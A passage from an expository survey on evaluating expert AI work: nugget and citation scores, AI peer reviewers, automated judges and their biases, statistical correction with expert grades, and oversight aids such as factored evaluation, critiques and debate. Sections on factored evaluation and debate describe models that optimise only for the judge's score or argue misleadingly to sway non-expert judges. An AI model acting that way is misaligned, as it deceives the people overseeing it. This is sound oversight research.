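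Researchers try to prevent this by giving the simulated user strict instructions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the user must answer from the background supplied or say that the question is irrelevant. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), which covers computational science, forbids the user from adding constraints and has the user tell the agent to make a reasonable assumption about anything the full task leaves open. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the user knows some of the rubric's criteria and reveals them only in reply to a direct question, so an agent that asks good questions is partly finding out how it will be graded.

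These rules affect the results, so an agent that habitually asks vague questions could look skilled on one benchmark and unskilled on another. For example, the agent might ask, "Could you give me more details?" In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), any question gets back all the text that the researchers removed, so this one works perfectly. The user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) would tell the agent to be more specific. In *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026), the user answers only if the question means much the same as one the researchers expected, and would probably reply "irrelevant".

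Strict rules can also cause the opposite error. If an agent asks the pharmacist what staff do when a delivery thaws early, she may realise that her page has to cover it. A simulated pharmacist whose background doesn't mention thawing has to call the question irrelevant, so the benchmark treats one of the most useful questions an expert could ask as a waste of time. Simulated users are a reasonable way to test whether an agent can recover a known detail, but a poor way to test whether it can help someone work out what she wants.

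### Listing the essential facts

Researchers can divide a finished response into small parts and judge each one. TREC has done this since 2003 with *nuggets*, which are facts that a judge can mark as present or absent in an answer. Ellen Voorhees described the original method, in which a judge first lists the nuggets for a question and decides which are "vital", meaning that a good answer must contain them. This list is close to a rubric made up only of facts. The judge then reads each answer and marks the nuggets it contains.

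TREC revived the method in 2024 for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and then writes an answer based on them. Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, give the main score as

recall = vital nuggets fully present in the answer / all vital nuggets

Other versions give half credit for partial matches and half weight to "okay" nuggets, which are useful but not essential.

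In the automated form, GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, labels each as vital or okay, and keeps the top 20. It then marks each answer against the list. In the mostly human form, judges edit GPT-4o's draft list, which takes about an hour per question, and mark the answers themselves.

One published example, about how African rulers contributed to the triangular slave trade, shows how much this can matter. GPT-4o found four of the automated list's nine vital nuggets in a sample answer, for a recall of 44%. The human judge found only one of the six on the human-edited list, for a recall of 17%. Both lists included, in the same words, the vital nugget that the rulers took captives to coastal slave forts. The answer said that they took captives to the coast to sell them. GPT-4o counted that as a full match, but the human judge did not count it at all,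 perhaps because the answer never mentions forts.

Across 45 sets of answers to 21 questions, the automated and human scores ranked the systems similarly, with a tau of 0.783. The average tau for single questions was lower, at 0.518. *The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a fuller analysis, found that agreement improved when people wrote or edited the nuggets and only the marking was automatic. It also found that models generally marked more strictly than people, unlike in the slave-trade example. Human judgement therefore seems more necessary for deciding what belongs on the list than for marking answers against it.

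Like the rubrics in DRBench Pro, nugget recall is unaffected by anything not on the list, including false statements. Longer answers also tended to score higher, even though TREC limited them to 400 words.

### Checking the citations

Citation scores partly fill this gap by testing whether an answer's sources support its claims. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claims they are attached to. *Citation recall* is the share of claims supported by their citations. A report with many irrelevant references has low precision, while one with many unsourced claims has low recall.

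Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, count full support as 1 and partial support as 0.5. Suppose the pharmacist's summary has three sentences. The source for the first supports half of it, the source for the second supports all of it, and the third has no source. Then

precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

Hwang and colleagues define the same terms differently. They accept partial support for precision but require full support for recall. The same three sentences would then have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.33, so scores from different benchmarks aren't comparable without the definitions.

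Judges often disagree about whether a passage supports a sentence. TREC's human judges, working without seeing GPT-4o's labels, chose the same level of support as GPT-4o, out of three, in 56% of 6,742 cases. Based on the published totals, chance alone would produce about 34% agreement, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.33. The human judges found no support in 35% of cases, compared with 18% for GPT-4o. To save money, both judged only the first source for each sentence, so a claim that needed two sources could look unsupported.

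Some disagreement between graders comes from how the task is divided. Hwang and colleagues first let experts and an automated judge each choose which claims to check. Their citation scores favored the same report in 50% to 63% of pairwise comparisons. In a follow-up where both assessed the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on recall and 75% on precision, so part of the original disagreement was probably about which claims to check.

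A cited source can support a claim that is still wrong. If the student's summary states the disputed lung result and cites only the original experiment, both citation scores are perfect. Only someone who knows about the failed replications would see the problem, and citation checking doesn't require judges to know about them.

### Judging criticisms one at a time

The largest test of dividing expert work is *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which covers reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, most of them from *Nature Communications*. The researchers split the journals' original human reviews into single criticisms and added reviews by three AI agents, which could read each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of papers in their own subfields.

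For each criticism, a scientist first decided whether it was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance from 0 to 2. If it was at least marginally significant, the scientist then decided whether it had enough evidence. Kim and colleagues call a criticism "fully positive" if it is correct, has the top significance rating and has enough evidence. The scientists also chose the best and worst human review of each paper, and said which AI reviews were at least as good as each.

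| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance | Enough evidence | Fully positive | Whole review at least as good as the best human one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best human** | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% | |
| **Worst human** | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% | |
| **GPT-5.2** | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% | 48.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% | 32.1% |
| **Gemini 3.0 Pro** | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% | 30.3% |

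The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. This is partly because they were instructed to raise only significant issues, and no more than five. Human reviewers had no such limit and may have included small corrections as a courtesy to the authors.

A second scientist independently judged 908 of the criticisms, with these results:

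| Question | Same verdict | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is there enough evidence? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that significance is the most subjective of the three, based on percentage agreement and AC1, a chance-corrected measure that stays high when nearly all verdicts are the same. Scientists gave different significance ratings to two criticisms in five, which matters to an author deciding what to fix. But kappa is slightly lower for correctness than for significance. Because most criticisms were correct, chance would produce about 80% agreement on correctness, and the scientists exceeded that by only about six points. They agreed that most criticisms were correct but did not agree well on which ones were wrong. The lack of a training session may have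 made this worse.

The comments also show that judging how much a criticism matters can require knowledge of the field. One criticism generated by GPT-5.2 was that a particle physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat the analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing, but called the criticism irrelevant because researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep such material internal. A judge from outside the field could confirm from the text that the details were missing and wrongly count this as a serious fault.

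### When the parts do not add up

A review seems to be more than the sum of its criticisms, because judging the criticisms one by one and judging the whole review can give different results. Kim and colleagues say the two methods agree, and both put the three models in nearly the same order, but the methods differ on how the models compare with people. Claude and Gemini had slightly higher fully positive rates on single criticisms than the best human reviewer. Yet the same scientists judged their whole reviews at least as good as that reviewer's less than a third of the time, even with ties counted in the models' favour. GPT-5.2 was well ahead on single criticisms but only about level on whole reviews.

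The number of criticisms probably explains some of this gap. The best human reviewers' criticisms received 544 fully positive verdicts, and GPT-5.2's received 259. A smaller share of the human criticisms than of GPT-5.2's were excellent, but a paper still got about twice as many excellent ones from the human review. Other explanations give less reason to trust the whole-review verdicts. The scientists knew which reviews came from AI, and they compared the AI reviews with a human review they had just picked as the best. The gap therefore shows that the methods can disagree, but not that the overall verdict is right.

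Judging items separately also hides repetition. Across all possible pairings of items from two AI reviewers, an estimated 20.9% of pairs made the same criticism, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Each repeat of a criticism can earn full marks, although the author learns little from reading it again.

Hwang and colleagues found a similar problem with research reports. The benchmark's score for coverage of the necessary points matched near-experts' own coverage ratings fairly well (tau-b = 0.49) but did not correlate with which report they preferred (0.00). The exact figures are unreliable because there were only 20 questions. One expert tended to prefer reports they had rated highly for relevance and coverage, while another cared most about relevance and well-supported claims. Averaging the benchmark's four measures predicted preferences better than any single measure, but no fixed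 set of weights would fit both experts.

Changing the weights cannot solve the problem if the value of one part depends on another. Suppose a summary that omits the lung experiment altogether is worth 0 to the student. One that reports only the original result is worth −5, because she may choose the wrong carrier. One that mentions only the failed replications is worth 1, and one that includes both is worth 4. If the score adds a fixed number of points for each fact, the original result must get −5 and the replications 1. The summary with both then scores −4, although it is the best of the four.

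A specialist can fix this case by adding an 8-point criterion for reporting the two together. But twenty facts make 190 pairs, and nobody will write criteria for all of them. Choosing the combinations that matter takes much of the expertise that dividing the response was supposed to make unnecessary.

Scores can also miss problems with order and emphasis. Moving the warning about refreezing from the top of the pharmacist's page to the bottom changes neither nugget recall nor the citation scores, but ward staff may never reach it. Researchers could test how much this matters by rearranging good reports without changing any sentence, then asking experts to compare the versions. If experts consistently preferred one order, a score that treated the versions as equal would be missing a difference that matters to them. A criterion such as "puts the refreezing warning first" would help, but only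 if the specialist already knew the reader's needs.

### Replacing the report with a short answer

The most drastic change is to replace the report with multiple-choice or short-answer questions. GPQA consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects and mixes multiple-choice questions with ones that need a short, exact answer.

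The student's request could become "Which organ takes up most of a standard fat particle injected into the blood?" The answer is the liver. A harder question might be which blood protein is mainly responsible. Judges only have to compare the answers with a key, as they would for a question about the storage temperature on a vaccine's label.

Multiple-choice scores do need a correction for guessing. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest, its expected score is

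score = k + (1 − k) / 4

A score of 70% then means that the model answered about 60% of the questions correctly without guessing. The formula assumes blind guesses, but a model that can rule out two options will guess correctly more often.

Much of what makes expert work hard to judge has disappeared, because the model no longer has to decide which facts the student needs or how much doubt to express. Specialists also have to choose questions with answers they can defend, so an unresolved dispute such as the lung result is unlikely to appear except as a question about what one paper reported. Malaviya and colleagues make a related distinction between answering a question, which meets a specific need for information, and carrying out a task with several steps towards a goal.

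Short answers are still useful for finding gaps in knowledge. A model that does badly on questions about mRNA carriers is unlikely to write a reliable summary of them. A high score is much weaker evidence that the summary will be reliable. In the study by Bean and colleagues, for example, people did not necessarily do well when using models with high exam scores.

Researchers could restore some realism by asking the reader the short questions instead of the model. Ward staff could read the pharmacist's page, then say what they would do with a delivery that had thawed early. Researchers could still check the answers against a key, and a warning buried at the bottom of the page would now lower the score.

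## Automated judges and assistance for human judges

Ward staff can show whether the pharmacist's page works, but testing every page on its readers would be slow, and there are too few experts to read everything that language models write. A language model can do some of the judging. It can also help a human judge who knows less about the subject than the person or model that wrote the response.

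### Setting up and checking an automated judge

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes an automated judge with the formula

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the response, C is the context that the researchers supply and ŷ is the verdict. The context normally includes the request and may include a rubric or a reference deliverable. If C leaves out the ward, an automated judge has to guess the reader, just as a human one does. *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey of the field, listed adapting the criteria to the target audience as a task for future research.

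*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes automated versions of pairwise comparison and absolute rating. The number of pairs to compare grows quickly, from 45 for 10 models to 190 for 20. Absolute ratings avoid this problem but may miss small differences, and they may shift when researchers change the judge.

Kim (2026) writes in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* that researchers who compare a judge with experts on a sample of responses often treat the model as a valid replacement if agreement passes a chosen threshold. They then use only the model's scores and set the expert grades aside.

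The level of agreement accepted between an automated judge and experts can be low. *AppellateGen* (2026), which tests whether models can write appeal-court judgments, had four legal experts review 50 cases. The automated judge agreed with them on a categorical verdict with a kappa of 0.452, and its scores for four qualities had rank correlations of 0.453 to 0.770 with theirs. The paper calls the agreement "robust" and the kappa "substantial", although 0.452 is moderate by a common rule of thumb. With 50 cases, the 95% interval for the lowest correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.65.

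Such checks also go out of date, because new models may write in ways the judge has not assessed before. Repeating the check requires more expert time. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions, warns that adding newer models becomes infeasible as the organisers lose access to the experts who took part.

### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

Early studies found that strong automated judges agreed with people on more than 80% of everyday chat requests. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this held for specialist questions. The researchers wrote 25 requests in dietetics and 25 in mental health, and collected answers from GPT-4o and the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer to each request in their field and explained why.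 GPT-4 did the same, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to act as an expert. The researchers later recruited ten lay people per field.

| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
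| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4 did modestly better than chance with the experts and much better with lay people. Szymanski and colleagues suggest the difference arises because developers train models mostly on lay people's preferences.

The percentages for GPT-4 are all multiples of four, as they would be if each came from 25 questions. In that case, acting as an expert changed the result on one question in each field, and the gap between lay people and experts was four or five questions. The researchers report the gap between lay people and experts as highly significant (p < 0.0001), but that seems to require treating every person's answer to the same question as independent evidence.

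The written explanations are more informative. The experts caught misleading claims about carbohydrates, and one psychologist called a response harmful because it gave someone a probable diagnosis from a few vague symptoms. GPT-4 often missed such problems and mostly repeated details from the answers. It also tended to treat more detailed answers as clearer, while the experts worried that too much detail would confuse a client. When GPT-4 acted as an expert, its agreement with psychologists about clarity fell from 70% to 40%, though on only about ten questions.

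GPT-4 is now obsolete, so these figures say little about current judges. The preference for length and detail has proved more durable.

### Judging long documents

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents LongJudgeBench, which compares automated judges with people on long texts. The responses average about 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with a few hundred in most earlier tests. They include research reports, scientific surveys, stories, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. The researchers tested seven models, one of them in two modes, and gave each a rubric, a reference, both or neither.

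The best combination, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max with a reference, gave the same verdict as the human judges 67.4% of the time. The average over all 32 combinations was 56.4%, and on medical reviews it was 49.8%.

Chen and colleagues compare these figures with the 50% that guessing would achieve on pairs, but a judge also gets no credit if it declares a tie where the human scores differ, if the text is too long for it to read, or if it refuses to answer. A score below 50% therefore doesn't show that the judge tends to pick the worse text. The researchers also did not test the newest flagship models, which may do better.

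References raised average accuracy by about six points on the datasets that had them. About three-quarters of that gain came from the reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 54.9% to 81.7%. In those tasks, the judge only had to decide whether a final answer was correct, and the reference contained the correct answer. On the other datasets, the average gain was about two points. Rubrics raised accuracy on one set of research reports from 54.8% to 70.8%, but lowered it on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys. Judges did slightly worse with both a rubric and a reference than with the reference alone.

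The order of the responses influenced some automated judges. When two stories were swapped, GPT-4o-mini reversed its choice on 78.7% of pairs and Kimi-K2.6 on 10.6%. GPT-5.2 reversed its choice on 55.6% of pairs of medical reviews. Averaging the results from both orders prevents this bias from favouring either response, but a judge that always picks the first response still provides no information about which is better.

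Length can mislead a judge. One asker wanted to know how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The response ran to about 12,000 tokens on simulation software and related topics but had only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Another asker wanted to know about a recent communication protocol, and the response described a different one. Qwen3-Max treated the two protocols as the same and gave the response 8.85, against a human score of 5.37. A lenient judge might give every report a high score and still rank them well, so the score gaps matter less than what the judge missed.

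The human scores also need careful interpretation. For 640 of the research reports, the annotators scored structure, presentation and bias, and did not try to check all the specialist facts. An automated judge that marked a report down for a subtle scientific error could therefore disagree with the human scores and be counted as less accurate.

### Agreeing with experts who disagree

Researchers often compare a judge's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The automated grader for GDPval fell about five percentage points short of this standard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge exceeded it. Five people compared each of ten pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge matched 68% of their individual verdicts, while any two of the people agreed with each other 58% of the time. The paper concludes that the judge may track the experts' consensus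 better than a typical individual does.

This is weak evidence that the judge is any good. Suppose that 70% of experts always prefer the longer of two summaries and 30% always prefer the shorter. Two experts chosen at random agree with probability

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

A program that always picks the longer of two summaries, without reading either, agrees with 70% of the experts. That is 12 points higher than the rate at which the experts agree with each other, and the program matches the majority every time. But if the student is among the 30% who want a short, selective summary, the program picks the wrong one in every pair she cares about.

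The real judge presumably did more than measure length. But when experts disagree, anything that reliably follows the most common preference will look better than an individual expert. The study also had only ten pairs, and the 95% interval for the judge's 68% is 54% to 80%.

Averaging can hide the experts' disagreement. For the medical reviews in LongJudgeBench, eight graduate students with backgrounds in medicine or biology compared each pair on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer A) to 4 (strongly prefer B). Their average determined the winner, with 2 counting as a tie. If five slightly prefer A (a score of 1) and three strongly prefer B (a score of 4), the average is about 2.1 and B wins. An automated judge that chooses A is then marked wrong, although most of the raters also preferred A.

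An average over many qualities can be just as misleading. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and automated judges, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 qualities. Kim also notes that high agreement doesn't show that the judge and the experts are rating the same thing. Guerdan and colleagues found that forcing experts to choose one rating when several seem reasonable can lead researchers to select the wrong judge.

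Using more automated judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when errors are correlated, a large panel may have only a few effective votes. If each pair of judges has an error correlation of c, the standard formula for k judges is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of c = 0.5, 32 judges provide about as much information as 1.9 independent ones. Running the same judge repeatedly doesn't ensure accuracy either. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes a study in which two small judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with a human panel's.

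### Correcting many automated scores with a few expert grades

Researchers don't have to choose between trusting an automated judge and discarding it. If experts grade a random sample of the responses, the difference between their grades and the judge's shows how far the judge's average is likely to be off. This is the idea behind *prediction-powered inference*, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) credits to Angelopoulos and colleagues. In its simplest form,

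estimate = mean automated score + mean (expert grade − automated score)

Suppose an automated judge scores 2,000 summaries from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.62. Experts grade a random 100 of them, and their grades average 0.08 lower than the judge's scores for the same summaries. The estimate is

0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54

This estimate stays unbiased even if the judge is badly biased, because the experts' grades are used to correct for the bias. But the experts must grade a random sample. If they grade only short summaries and the judge overrates long ones most, a correction of 0.08 will be too small. Each model also needs its own correction, since a judge may favour responses from models like itself.

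The method saves expert time only if the automated scores help predict the expert grades. To allow for a judge that predicts them poorly, researchers can give its scores a weight w:

estimate = mean expert grade + w × (mean automated score for all responses − mean automated score for the expert-graded ones)

Suppose the judge's scores for the 100 summaries averaged 0.60 and the experts' scores averaged 0.52. With w = 1, the estimate is 0.52 + 0.02, or 0.54 as before. With w = 0.5 it is 0.53, and with w = 0 it is the experts' average, 0.52.

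With the best weight and plentiful automated scores, n expert grades are worth as much as

n / (1 − ρ²)

grades without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between automated scores and expert grades. A correlation of 0.5 makes 100 expert grades worth about 133, and a correlation of 0.8 makes them worth about 278. With exactly 2,000 automated scores, Kim's formula gives slightly less, about 131 and 255. If expert grades have a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error for 100 grades alone is about 0.059. It falls to 0.051 with a correlation of 0.5 and to 0.037 with a correlation of 0.8.

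A badly chosen weight can make the estimate worse than using expert grades alone. If the automated scores and expert grades have equal variance and a correlation of 0.3, applying the full correction (w = 1) to 100 expert grades gives an estimate only as precise as one from about 71 expert grades alone. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) found such a loss in two tasks about politeness. Tuning the weight mostly avoids the loss but brings little gain when the correlation is low. In an experiment with human preferences in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), the tuned version brought only a marginal improvement.

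Disagreement among experts also limits the gain. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used the weighted method before it had its present name, and proved that no other unbiased method using the same scores can guarantee a lower variance. They measured the judge's correlation with the average opinion of very many people, and counted the noise in single grades separately:

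gain = (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

Here γ is the variation between people's grades of the same response, divided by the variation in quality between responses. If γ is 1, a correlation of 0.8 with average opinion makes 100 grades worth about 147, not 278. Even a perfect correlation would make them worth only 200.

An automated judge can multiply the value of expert grades by at most 1 / (1 − r), where r is the reliability of a single expert. It reaches this limit when it perfectly predicts average opinion. At a reliability of 0.269, which is close to the psychiatrists' for relevance, 100 expert grades combined with such a judge are worth about 137 grades without it. Asking the experts a better question might raise the limit, which a better automated judge cannot do. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to improve summaries by editing them, and counted the edits instead of collecting ratings,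 the variation between people fell to about a third of what it was with ratings.

In practice, Chaganty and colleagues saved only 7–13% of the cost of human grading. Their automated scores came from older methods that compare a text with a reference, and current models should often predict grades better. In Kim's example, an automated judge's scores explain 70% of the variation in expert grades, so researchers could match the precision of 200 expert grades with 65, plus 2,000 automated scores. They would need a pilot study to estimate how well the judge predicts expert grades, and if the pilot overestimated this, they would collect too few.

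Researchers can also have experts spend more of their time on the qualities the judge grades least well. In Kim's examples, this reduces the number of expert grades by at most 12.9%. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends starting more simply, by using automated scores to organise the sample that people will grade, and adding further corrections only if they justify their cost.

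The corrected score of 0.54 estimates the average grade these experts would have given if they had graded all 2,000 summaries. If they graded with the student in mind, but the summaries were for ward staff, the extra automated scores make the estimate more precise without making it relevant to ward staff.

### Experts who care only about their score

The correction also assumes that the experts can recognise a good response. Andreas Stuhlmüller, founder of the research organisation Ought, considered what to do when the person scoring an answer knows much less than the expert who wrote it. In his example, someone who wears glasses wants to know whether to have laser eye surgery. Many human or machine experts could help, but they care only about the score the person gives their answer. Stuhlmüller asks whether some arrangement could make them as helpful as experts who cared about the person.

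The person cannot wait for the outcome, which may take years and be hard to interpret. They cannot check all the reasoning either, because they are asking experts in order to use knowledge they don't have themselves. "The risks outweigh the benefits" and "the surgery will pay for itself in ten years" may look like equally good answers. The assumption that experts care about nothing else is too simple for people, as Stuhlmüller acknowledges, but it is a reasonable first description of a model trained to get high scores from judges.

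He proposes *factored evaluation*, which breaks the big question into smaller ones until the person can judge the answers. For example, anyone can open a clinical trial and check which factors it mentions. Once the person can reward good answers to small questions, they can use those answers to judge answers to slightly larger questions, and so on up to the original question.

Ought tried this with people who had read an article on Project Habakkuk, a British plan during the Second World War to build an aircraft carrier from ice and wood pulp. One person gave an honest answer about whether the carrier could have worked, and another tried to mislead a judge who had not read the article. The misleading answer was that the ship might have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge might hear, as support for this answer, that a television programme had built a boat from the material.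 A further question would produce a quotation showing that the boat was small and that its builders doubted a full-sized ship would work.

Stuhlmüller presents this as an early experiment and reports no success rate. The article was enough to answer every small question, but no document shows whether the disputed mRNA result is real. Still, a series of small questions could lead a near-expert to the two failed replications, which would be much better than trusting a fluent paragraph.

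### Critiques and debate

A model can also help a judge by writing a *critique*, which lists possible faults for the judge to check. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which people looked for flaws in summaries of texts. People who saw model-written critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who worked without them. But this task was much easier than expert work, because people could check a summary against its source.

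In a *debate*, two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Supporters hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute, which would make honesty the winning strategy. If one model tells the pharmacist that every mRNA product can stay in an ordinary fridge for a month, the other only has to cite one label that forbids it.

According to Recchia and colleagues, several experiments have found that judges choose the right answer more often after a debate than after hearing from a single model. With the same judge, accuracy also rises when the debaters are more capable. However, the single model had to argue for a randomly assigned answer, right or wrong, so doing better than it is a fairly low standard. Many of the experiments also used questions about short stories that the judge could not read in full, so the debaters' advantage over the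 judge was access to a text rather than years of training. A later study added mathematics, programming and logic, and debate still generally did better there, especially when the debaters could choose which answer to defend.

Debate may become less useful as questions get harder. Experts often recognise patterns they can't explain. Recchia and colleagues give the example of predicting the next word in a document, where a model might correctly identify the most likely word but have better arguments for another. If judges reward the better argument, training will favour the answer that is easier to defend. A specialist in lung delivery who distrusts the original mouse experiment because "the images look wrong" could lose to someone who quotes its published figures. Judges who can't follow the technical details may also rely on fluency or their existing beliefs.

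### The right verdict for the wrong reason

Suppose an automated critic wrongly flags the storage temperature in the mRNA summary as an error, and a near-expert believes the critique and rejects the summary. The summary should be rejected, but because it misrepresents the lung result. An experiment that checks only whether judges reject bad responses would count the false critique as a success.

To detect such cases, researchers need to know where the errors are. FindTheFlaws contains long answers in medicine, science, mathematics, law, programming and Lojban, an artificial language, with experts' notes explaining the errors in the flawed ones. The work was slow; for one medical set, doctors spent a median of 29 minutes on each of 319 questions. For 97 of these, neither of the two doctors chose the answer in the key, so the researchers marked them as unreliable and left them out of the results.

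Recchia and colleagues asked both models and people to say whether a solution, argument or sentence was correct or flawed, and to identify the error in the flawed ones. The table gives the human results. The surgery figures come from a majority vote of three doctors.

| Material | Right verdict | Same error as in the expert notes |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 57.7% | 34.4% |
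| Arguments about whether code works | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Legal arguments | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Arguments about surgery | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Arguments about Lojban | 92.3% | 86.7% |

The legal and programming experts nearly always knew that something was wrong, but gave the same reason as the notes only about 60% of the time. This may understate their ability, because an automated judge decided whether two descriptions matched, and an expert might have found a real error that the notes did not mention. The researchers also made the medical questions hard by choosing mostly ones that GPT-4 got wrong.

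Models showed a similar gap. GPT-4o was close to the best models at telling correct solutions from flawed ones in several sets, but clearly worse at finding the error. The strongest models tested, from early 2025, matched or beat the human results on most of the sets, so newer models may have little room to improve on those sets.

Bad reasoning is even harder to find when it leads to the right conclusion. The researchers had GPT-4 argue for the correct verdict on a piece of code in 648 programming problems, and experts found faults in 323 of the arguments. When other programmers looked for the faults in arguments of this kind, their explanations matched the notes on those faults only 26.4% of the time. A judge who looks mainly at the conclusion could therefore approve a critique or a debater's argument that is partly false.

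### Assistance without an answer key

In most expert writing, nobody has marked the errors in advance, but recent studies of research papers give some idea of how well models criticize such work. In the study of AI reviewers by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, scientists judged 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms correct. If errors are independent, five such criticisms have about a 52% chance of including at least one that is wrong. A specialist may quickly dismiss a wrong criticism, but a near-expert needs a way to check it.

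A critic also has to show which faults matter, and the automated reviewer in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do this. A human judge with half an hour would probably find three well-supported objections in order of importance more useful than thirty in no particular order.

A persuasive critic can also make a judge less accurate. When Hwang and colleagues showed experts an automated judge's verdicts, near-experts changed their own verdicts to match more often than deep-experts did. Without an answer key, it is hard to tell how many of those changes were corrections. Researchers could test whether critiques help or mislead judges by adding known errors to real reports, then giving some judges accurate critiques and others misleading ones. The useful measure would be the number of errors judges find with help minus the number of correct claims they reject.

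This test works for errors, because the failed replications and the storage temperatures are matters of fact for any reader, but it does not work for audience or purpose. A critic may say that the student's summary is too narrow, and an opponent may reply that a shorter list is more useful. Both arguments can be sound, but a judge who does not already know that the student has read the main reviews cannot learn it from either one, and can only choose the more convincing guess about her.

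Factored evaluation has the same problem. The laser-surgery question eventually depends on how much the person dislikes wearing glasses and how much risk they will accept, and more medical evidence will not settle either. A model can point out that the answer depends on these preferences and suggest asking about them, which would be useful, but the person has to supply the answer.

On an ill-defined task, even the person asking may not have decided what they want. A debate could help the student choose between a broad survey and a recommendation by showing what each would leave out. It could also push her towards the view of the more fluent debater. Scoring the debate by whether she ends up agreeing with a panel of experts would not distinguish these outcomes, especially if the panel had read the same arguments. If three judges all read that a selective summary is "incomplete", they may all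 mark it down. Their agreement would then rise even though none of them had learned what she needed.
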